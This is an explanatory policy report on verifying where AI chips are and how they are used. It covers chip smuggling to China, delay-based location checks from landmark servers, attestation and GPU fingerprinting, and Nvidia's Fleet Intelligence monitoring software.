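# Monitoring where AI chips are and how they are used, with network taps and independent certifiers

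## What is to be monitored, and by whom

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's TPU, are processors for training and running large AI models. Monitoring them means gathering evidence about where they are and what they compute. The US government wants that evidence because it restricts who may buy the best chips. Some researchers want it because states may one day agree to limits on AI, and each would then need a way to check that the others comply. Location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply are already in commercial use, while network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's cables, are still mostly proposals.

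### Why the chips

An advanced AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by controlling compute. The basic argument for it is that a chip is in one place at a time and someone has to make, ship and install it, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on compute than on data or algorithms.

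Monitoring is easier because few firms can make the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. China's leading alternative is Huawei, and the Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Even with so few suppliers, chips can still reach unauthorized buyers. CSIS also relays the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

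The chips are expensive, and the servers that hold them are bulky. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press figures for one Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Server makers put a handful of these chips in a machine that may weigh several thousand pounds and be as big as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*.

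Developers of the most advanced models also need a great many chips together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports 220,000 to 230,000 in the AI company xAI's Colossus One cluster. Because of the large upfront cost, many developers rent chips from cloud companies. Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to use those companies as record keepers and verifiers, much as governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to help stop money laundering.

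It is less certain how long chips will remain such a good point of control. If better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites, inspectors will have to watch far more places to catch the same activity. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume both will happen and still think verification can work, but only if it covers small data centres as well as large ones.

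### Export controls and the ways around them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, selected the restricted chips by their arithmetic performance and their network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but less bandwidth, and BIS revised the rules to cover those too. The rules have changed several times since. As of September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the United States barred sales to China of the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell family,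 and decided case by case on sales of the weaker H20 and the more powerful H200.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that Chinese companies get restricted chips mainly by smuggling or renting them. Smuggling is easier because chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. Grunewald told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the hardware legally, relabels it, ships it to China, and vanishes. GZERO Media reports that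 US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with routing $510 million worth of servers to China. The smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

Customers in China can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them in, by renting time on another company's servers in a Southeast Asian data centre. They send in work and receive results over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this trade with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of US AI chips. Days before the rules changed, Grunewald wrote that such rental was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's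 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But in November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of China's total compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a single newer chip can count for more than one. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that sum down for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. On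 the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one seems to handle, added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, and got about 700,000.

Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI considers values from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

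Other evidence points to a large trade but does not settle its size. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million GPUs, which would be near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, but this is the outlet's own guess, since SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count.

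Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out rented chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Where a chip is, and what it computes

Detecting smuggling requires different evidence from detecting who is renting a chip. Suppose a GPU is in the Singapore data centre listed in its export papers. It could be serving a US university or a Chinese military contractor (CSIS's examples). Hourly location checks over a year would reveal if someone shipped the chip to Shenzhen, but not if a customer in Shenzhen logged in and used it.

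Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* uses a similar Singapore example to argue against location tracking in general, which seems to go too far. The example shows that location evidence is useless against renting, but smuggling is a matter of where the chips are, and on Epoch AI's numbers it is a big enough problem to justify collecting location evidence for it alone.

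Finding out what a chip computes is harder, and how hard depends on how much the inspector wants to know. Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data how much compute a customer has used, and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one (inference). They do not think a cloud company can currently establish what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Customers have obvious reasons to refuse that access.

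### Operator, verifier and certifier

The operator is whoever runs the chips and must account for their use. Technical papers call this party the prover. The verifier, for example a regulator or a foreign government, checks the operator's claims. The two can easily reach an impasse, because the operator will not hand over raw evidence that contains trade or state secrets, and the verifier will not take the operator's word for what the evidence contains. One way to resolve this is to use a certifier, a body independent of the operator that examines the evidence and issues a statement others can rely on.

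A chipmaker, a hired inspector or an auditor could act as certifier, and so could a sealed machine that takes in confidential data and releases only an agreed report. Harack and colleagues propose something like this machine, a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving computations.

Independent inspection is difficult to get in practice. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections. But according to GZERO Media, the inspectors are often local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

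### From the chip to the outside cable

The layout of a data centre determines where a verifier could collect evidence. The chips sit inside servers, commonly eight GPUs to a server. The servers slide into racks, which are tall metal cabinets that supply them with power. Cables connect the servers to switches, which send each piece of data to the right server and so join thousands of servers into one cluster. Far fewer cables leave the site to connect it to the outside world.

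Network engineers picture the outside world at the top of a diagram, so they call traffic between a data centre and the outside "north-south" and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". A user's question and the model's answer are north-south traffic. Training a large model generates a huge amount of east-west traffic, because each chip handles part of the job and has to keep exchanging intermediate results with the others. A tap on the outside cable could record a customer's files arriving and a finished model leaving, but it would miss nearly all the traffic from the training itself. Taps on the inside cables could record that traffic, but there are far more of those cables and they carry far more data.

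CSIS notes that many data centres operate behind firewalls, with intermittent internet access or none, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at the same time. A verifier therefore cannot conclude that somebody has moved a chip just because it fails to respond to a query.

### Hashes and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, the result of a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. Imagine that two people sign a contract and give a notary only its hash, a string of 64 characters. Years later they disagree about the wording, and one of them produces a copy. The notary runs the calculation on that copy. If anyone has altered so much as a comma, the string comes out completely different, and until that day the notary never needed to see the contract. An operator could likewise hand over hashes of its network traffic now and keep the traffic itself private.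 An inspector who later gained access to the records could tell whether the operator had changed them in the meantime. (The inspector could not tell from the hash whether the records were honest to begin with. A false record has a perfectly good hash.)

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and configuration, made with a secret key stored inside it. Many bank cards work the same way. The shop's terminal sends the card a new number each time, and the card uses its key to compute a reply that no other card could produce. The terminal can check the reply although the key never leaves the card, and a thief can't reuse an old reply because the number has changed. Transformer reports that modern GPUs have this feature, and that developers have demonstrated it on H100s as part of a location check. The check gets the location by timing the reply, because the signature identifies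 only the chip that answered, not where it is or who is using it.

### Two settings for the same tools

A state that enforces its own export rules has a good deal of leverage. The United States can require chipmakers to build in certain features before they export, as the proposed Chip Security Act would do for location checks. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats the ability to verify compliance as essential to enforcement, but verification can be imperfect and still be worthwhile. Feldgoise told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible and that the broad aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. A method that produces good leads and makes smuggling more expensive serves that aim, even if some smugglers evade it.

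Rival states that want to check an agreement are in a much harder position. Each may be both operator and verifier, neither can give orders to the other's chipmakers, and either may suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. The chips may also be used for military or intelligence work, so the openness needed to demonstrate compliance could make a state less secure. There is some precedent for overcoming such problems. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually enabled the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. On AI, they judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, much of it devoted to building and installing verification hardware.

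## Locating a chip by the time its replies take

Harack and colleagues foresee five years of work on checking what chips compute. Checking where chips are takes much less work, because advanced AI chips can already sign a message and the remaining step is to time their replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a computer in Singapore sends a chip a question and receives the answer within 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip cannot be in Shanghai.

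Locating a chip by the time its replies take is called delay-based location verification. Many people call it ping-based, after the ping, a short test message that one computer sends another to see whether it responds. Computer scientists developed most versions of it for cloud storage, to catch companies that broke their contracts by moving customers' data abroad to save money. Companies already use pings to check where their data sits, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for applying the idea to AI chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

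### From a delay to a distance

The verifier needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock. The chip signs the number, as in any attestation, and sends the result back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature to make sure the reply did not come from another machine closer to the landmark.

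It matters that the landmark, rather than the chip, does the timing. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that if a chip measures its own distance from well-known servers, the operator of a private data centre can run impostors of those servers. The chip will then calculate that it is 5 ms from a server on another continent. The chip could guard against this by requiring signatures from the servers. If the landmark does the timing, the chip does not need a trustworthy clock.

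The landmark turns the delay into a distance with one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round trip − processing time) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 ms and the processing time is negligible, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal went through fibre, and within 1,500 km whatever it went through. The blog post *AI Compute Governance* gets these two figures from a real delay, the typical 10 ms between Microsoft's two cloud regions in South Korea. Circles with these radii reach well beyond the country. The formula gives the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark, which is usually much more than its actual distance.

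Each millisecond of processing time that the verifier subtracts shrinks the circle's radius by 100 km at fibre speed. If the verifier allows 3 ms for signing and the chip needs only 1 ms, the circle's radius will be 200 km too small, and the circle may exclude the chip's true location. The verifier can avoid this error by subtracting only the shortest time that any such chip could take, or nothing. *AI Compute Governance* expects signing to take under a millisecond, so a verifier who ignores it loses less than 100 km of precision.

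The choice of signal speed matters more. IAPS gives an example using measured delays to a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. A chip resold to Shanghai has a one-way delay of 24.24 ms, which puts it within 4,848 km. That area includes much of China, so the authorities have a reason to investigate.

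At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 km and reaches the Chinese coast, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS thought this stricter rule might fail to clear properly located chips in more than half of cases. But nobody can beat the stricter rule. The fibre rule assumes that the operator has no faster route, such as a radio or laser link, and IAPS would keep the vacuum figure in reserve in case that assumption becomes unsafe.

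With several landmarks, the verifier can draw several circles, and the chip has to be inside all of them. For example, one reply might put a chip within 500 km of Singapore and another within 500 km of Jakarta. The two cities are about 890 km apart, so the circles overlap only in a strip about 110 km wide, over southern Sumatra and the island of Bangka.

Real overlaps are rarely so precise, because internet traffic does not travel in straight lines. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. It also gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For 356 ms, the formula gives a radius of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this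 measurement rules out no location. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods between 10 and 1,000 km. The best published results have a median error under 10 km, but they depend on many well-placed landmarks.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), relaying an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which people use to look for lost phones. The comparison makes the method sound more precise and more intrusive than it is. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a delay check doesn't reveal what a customer is doing with the chip or exactly where the chip is. The check also doesn't disable the chip. Disabling chips outside an approved area is called geofencing, and is a separate and more contentious proposal.

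### Can a landmark in Singapore rule out China?

Southeast Asia is the obvious place to try the formula because many smuggled chips pass through it. Singapore is about 2,200 km from the nearest part of mainland China. A signal needs at least 22 ms for the round trip through fibre, or 14.7 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. The table applies both speeds to four possible round-trip times, from which the verifier has already subtracted processing time.

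| Round trip to Singapore | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at light speed | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

(The Chinese island of Hainan is a little closer, about 2,000 km from Singapore, and ruling it out as well lowers the two limits to about 20 and 13 ms.)

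A chip in a Singapore data centre should pass easily, because a landmark in the same city is at most a few dozen kilometres away. For chips elsewhere in the region, the result depends on how direct the cables are. If connections around Singapore were as good as the one between Tokyo and Osaka, chips up to about 600 km from the landmark could pass under the light-speed rule, including those in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km away. *AI Compute Governance* assumes much slower connections in one of its examples, which would cut the range to about 245 km and exclude Kuala Lumpur. Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, is out of range either way and needs its own landmark, because the round trip would take 14 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre.

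A landmark in Singapore can therefore rule out mainland China for chips in Singapore and at least southern Malaysia. It cannot reliably distinguish between the two countries, because a 2 ms reply could come from a data centre on either side of the strait. That would matter if an export licence named a particular site, but it doesn't affect the check for whether a chip has gone to China.

Seoul is much harder because it is 38 km from the border with North Korea. To rule out North Korea, a reply would have to come back within 0.38 ms at fibre speed, and computing the signature alone might take longer. China is about 390 km from Seoul across the Yellow Sea, so ruling it out allows a more realistic 3.9 ms.

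IAPS calls a place "in coverage" if it is farther from any restricted country than the radius a landmark can establish. On this basis, it thinks several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need one for each major city or subregion.

### Why added delay only widens the circle

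An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Congestion, indirect cable routes and deliberate stalling all lengthen the round trip, which enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. A fast signed reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is hardly evidence of where it is.

*AI Compute Governance* raises the concern that ordinary congestion would often push honest chips over the time limit and cause false alarms. It proposes correcting for this by comparing the signed reply with a plain ping to the same address. A simpler remedy is to ask many times and keep the fastest reply. If 99 replies take 40 ms and one takes 3 ms, the chip was within 300 km (at fibre speed) when it sent the fast reply, and the slower ones do not count against it. Repetition does not help when the route is always long, as between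 Seoul and Shanghai. The verifier then has to find a better-connected landmark.

Whether stalling helps a smuggler depends on what the verifier checks. In IAPS's example, a chip is registered in Gdansk, Poland, but is really about 100 km away in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave. The smuggler passes if the verifier checks only that Gdansk is inside the circle of possible locations, and a slower reply makes passing easier. But if the reply must be fast enough to rule out Russia, stalling makes the smuggler fail. IAPS therefore recommends a hard time limit. AI Frontiers adds that a chip whose possible area covers half the globe would attract suspicion for that reason alone.

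Some systems use the typical delays on each route to estimate a chip's most probable location. These systems are easier to fool than those that only set an upper bound on the chip's distance. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Other work it cites found that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimate by about 700 km. A hijacked landmark could also undermine the simple upper bound by reporting a fast reply that it never received.

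IAPS also worries that a smuggler with a private fibre connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. This is a serious problem for systems that assume ordinary internet delays, but less so for the plain formula. A private line can remove congestion and detours, which at best shrinks the circle until its edge reaches the chip's true position. To get the chip outside the circle, the smuggler would need something faster than fibre, and IAPS doubts that this would work in practice because converting the signal between media takes time.

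### Why not GPS or internet addresses

A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. The civilian signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. IAPS also mentions a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the yacht's instruments showing anything wrong. The chips would also need receivers, and satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls.

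An IP address, the number that tells the internet where to deliver data, is easier to look up and just as easy to disguise. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that databases place in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that a proxy, which passes traffic along under its own address, could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, treats the location as more or less settled.

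Smugglers would want to use the same trick in the other direction, with a relay in Malaysia that gives a chip in Shenzhen a Malaysian address. The relay does not help against a timed reply, because the message still has to travel from Malaysia to Shenzhen and back.

### Tests on real chips

Transformer reports that a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building a network. The demonstration supports the claim that existing H100s can take part in such a check. Transformer does not name the team or give an error distance, so its report does not show how precisely the method can locate a chip.

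Nvidia has developed optional software for its customers that times messages to Nvidia's servers to infer which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the chips already have the necessary hardware and that Nvidia would only need to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls them.

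All of this relies on the key staying secret. Anyone who copied a chip's key into a decoy could leave the decoy in Singapore to answer the landmark and use the real chip elsewhere. Petrie says the key is on the chip itself and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically possesses the chip, as a smuggler would. Since each chip would have its own key, the smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That may make the attack uneconomic for a reseller with a few thousand GPUs, but perhaps not for a state.

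Tee and Happel therefore want to identify a chip by its physical peculiarities. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and their program brings out the differences by making the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Each processor records the number it found there, which shows its place in the order. The program repeats the race many times, and the full list of numbers is the chip's fingerprint.

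One fingerprint per chip would not be enough, because the operator could save it and send it again after moving the chip. Tee and Happel's program therefore produces a different fingerprint for each seed, a number that determines which part of each processor joins the race and how long it waits. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale, and the landmark would later send one of those seeds it had not yet used.

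They rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and the other two as later checks, and matched each check to the most similar record. With a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. With the better match of two runs, they identified it every time, which is the "up to 100%" in the paper's abstract. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result is 98.5 to 100 percent. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

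Tee and Happel presented this at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and call it a proof of concept. Picking one GPU out of 24 is little evidence of how similar the two most similar GPUs in a million would be. In a location check, the chip that should answer the landmark is also already known, so the check depends on the chance that another chip would pass for it, which a matching rate among 24 candidates does not provide. Tee and Happel have yet to establish whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature, and whether somebody could simulate a chip well enough to not need the real one.

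Timing may be the bigger obstacle. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract before it can calculate a distance. If the run time varies by 1 percent, or an operator can speed the program up by 1 percent, the error is 29 ms. At fibre speed that is 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to China. Tee and Happel require that the run time be consistent and that nobody be able to shorten it, but they do not show that their program meets either condition. Unless the fingerprint becomes much faster or its run time extremely predictable, it can help to show which chip is answering but not how far away it is.

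### Chips that do not answer

The check works only on a chip that has power and a connection. Avellar notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers relabel and divert them. A landmark might receive no replies for months after a sale, and the first sign of a problem might be the buyer's failure to bring the chips online.

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they are kept off the internet, usually for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, would let these sites have periodic on-site audits instead. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told the publication Semiconductor Engineering about another approach, in which machines regularly ping their neighbours to detect if one leaves. This shows whether the machines are still together but not where they are, so it would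 not detect a smuggler moving them all at once.

It is therefore hard to tell why a chip has stopped replying. The chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, in storage, switched off to save power or behind a new firewall. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious and investigate it. Tech Policy Press objects that honest companies would then spend time and money on unproven systems and on explaining false positives, while sophisticated smugglers carried on smuggling.

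If 1 percent of a million chips failed to answer in a given month, the authorities would have 10,000 chips to account for. They would need to make far fewer inquiries than that, though, because chips come in large batches. One phone call could cover a thousand unresponsive GPUs in one data centre, since the operator of a legitimate site would normally know where they were. IAPS also thinks regulators would prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper. A central registry of who bought each chip and where it should be would make missing chips easier to spot.

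Estimates of how many landmark servers the system needs have gone up. In 2024 IAPS thought that several dozen at most would be enough to keep chips out of restricted countries, with each costing roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers would cost at most $900,000 over three years at those prices, in line with its total of under $1 million. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers also says that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed only at the countries of greatest concern could be smaller. Even the highest of these sums is tiny compared with the billions of dollars' worth of hardware that a single company like Megaspeed can import.

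Delay checks are better suited to enforcing export rules against smugglers than to verifying a treaty between rival states. IAPS expects them to deter companies that are afraid of getting caught, and probably also shell companies that are willing to cheat but want to stay hidden, since these would have to keep up a consistent false location all the time. A government that does not mind discovery could defeat the checks, though it would have to build and maintain the means to do so.

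*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, gives the most thorough comparison of ping-based checks with the alternatives. The three researchers consider pings and physical inspections the two best ways to verify a chip's location. In an accompanying cost-benefit analysis, CSET finds that pings are more cost-effective, but that the most effective system would probably add a small number of inspections. Inspectors can visit warehouses or air-gapped sites that no landmark can reach, and can find out why a chip has stopped responding.

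## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Megaspeed investigation

Nvidia now monitors some of its customers with software on their servers and visits to their sites, roughly the mix that CSET recommends. It introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for running a data centre, and a year later presented it to the US Senate as a defence against smuggling. By then senators were also asking about Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, and the case is a good test of how far anyone can rely on a seller to vouch for its own chips.

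### What the customer installs

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program, called an agent, on each of the customer's servers and a service that Nvidia hosts in its cloud. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, an engineer at the customer downloads the agent, creates an enrolment token (a password with an expiry date) and runs a command that connects the agent to the service. The server then appears on a dashboard within about five minutes. The service keeps the data it receives for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

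The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation, according to Nvidia's published description of it. It also records errors, the server's network and disk use, and the versions of its driver software. Operators need this information to find overheating or failing parts, but it does not identify whose work a GPU is running.

The service can also use attestation to check that a GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that attestation works only on the last two. This leaves out the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. Other developers have already used an H100's signature in a location check, so the limit seems to lie in Nvidia's service, not in the chip. Until Nvidia changes this, Fleet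 Intelligence has to rely on unverified data from the server about which Hopper chips are inside it.

### Who sees a chip's location

Customers can sort their servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. A new server's zone is "Unassigned" until the customer sets it. Nvidia's user guide describes no other record of a server's location. Nothing in the assignment step would stop an operator from assigning a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Johor.

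Nvidia has also developed a way to infer location from network delays, which would not depend on the customer's label. But it does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Jacobs, however, writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see if its chips turn up in a region where they are not permitted. They may both be right about different customers. In any case, Nvidia's service receives the agent's messages from an IP address, which gives Nvidia a rough idea of where an honest customer's servers are, but very little information about a customer who uses a relay.

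The customer's administrator enables the dashboard for a team, and by default only that team can see it. Regulators see it only if the customer or Nvidia shows it to them.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends. But the operator controls the server and could run an altered copy that reports plausible temperatures for GPUs that are not there. On Blackwell and later chips, attestation should expose the missing GPUs, but Nvidia would also have to time the reply to detect a real GPU in the wrong country.

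### From an option to a requirement

When Nvidia announced the software, it stressed that the service was optional and that its GPUs contained no hardware for tracking them. Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to take part. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) presented it mainly as a way to find hot spots, faulty parts and idle GPUs, and named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN among its early users.

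In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a company that refuses could miss out on both. Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners also had to enrol to keep their status.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require the software at all neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. Huang was due to answer questions in the House of Representatives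 on 1 December. On 3 December he told the Senate that Nvidia had built Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

Accounts of the announcement differ on who will verify the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. According to TechRadar, Nvidia will. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* and TecnoAndroid, the operators will, using Nvidia's software. If Nvidia does the verification, it acts as a certifier and takes some responsibility for the results, whereas if the operators do it, Nvidia only supplies the software and they present their own results.

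Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how an audit would check a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for operators who don't comply. It is also unclear which chips a neocloud must enrol. TecnoAndroid lists the three chip generations that the software can run on, and the list leaves out the A100, an older chip that the United States still bars from sale to China.

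### How much it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. TechInformed reports plans for more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Korea, and Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, has "hundreds of thousands". If DGX Cloud has at least 200,000, then it, Megaspeed and xAI's Colossus One cluster together account for more than 550,000. Even if those were the only Nvidia GPUs, Fleet Intelligence would cover about a fifth of them. The true share must be far smaller, since this count leaves out the largest American cloud companies.

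Which chips Nvidia covers matters more than how many. An operator who volunteers for monitoring is unlikely to be a smuggler, so the first 100,000 GPUs were probably among those least in need of watching. Requiring foreign neoclouds to enrol brings in a riskier group, but the requirement still applies only to companies that openly rent out chips. It misses a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and ships them to Shenzhen, because that company is not a neocloud and has no partner status to lose.

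Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud companies to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China. Fleet Intelligence cannot check this by itself, so Nvidia would need the cloud companies' customer records.

### Visits to the site

BIS sends officials to customers' sites to check that chips are at the locations listed in the export papers. Fleet Intelligence could make these visits harder to cheat. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers after shipping the real ones onward. An empty dummy would fail an attestation check, but one connected to a network could forward the attestation request to the real GPU in another country, so the inspector would also want to time the reply. Because Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, a cheap computer inside the dummy could send fake readings for an H100.

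Fortune (2025) cites a report from December 2024 that Nvidia had asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that the buyers still had their servers. Prosecutors have since charged Super Micro employees with smuggling. The charges show the risk of assigning audits to a company whose staff might be involved in smuggling, though they don't show that the audits were dishonest.

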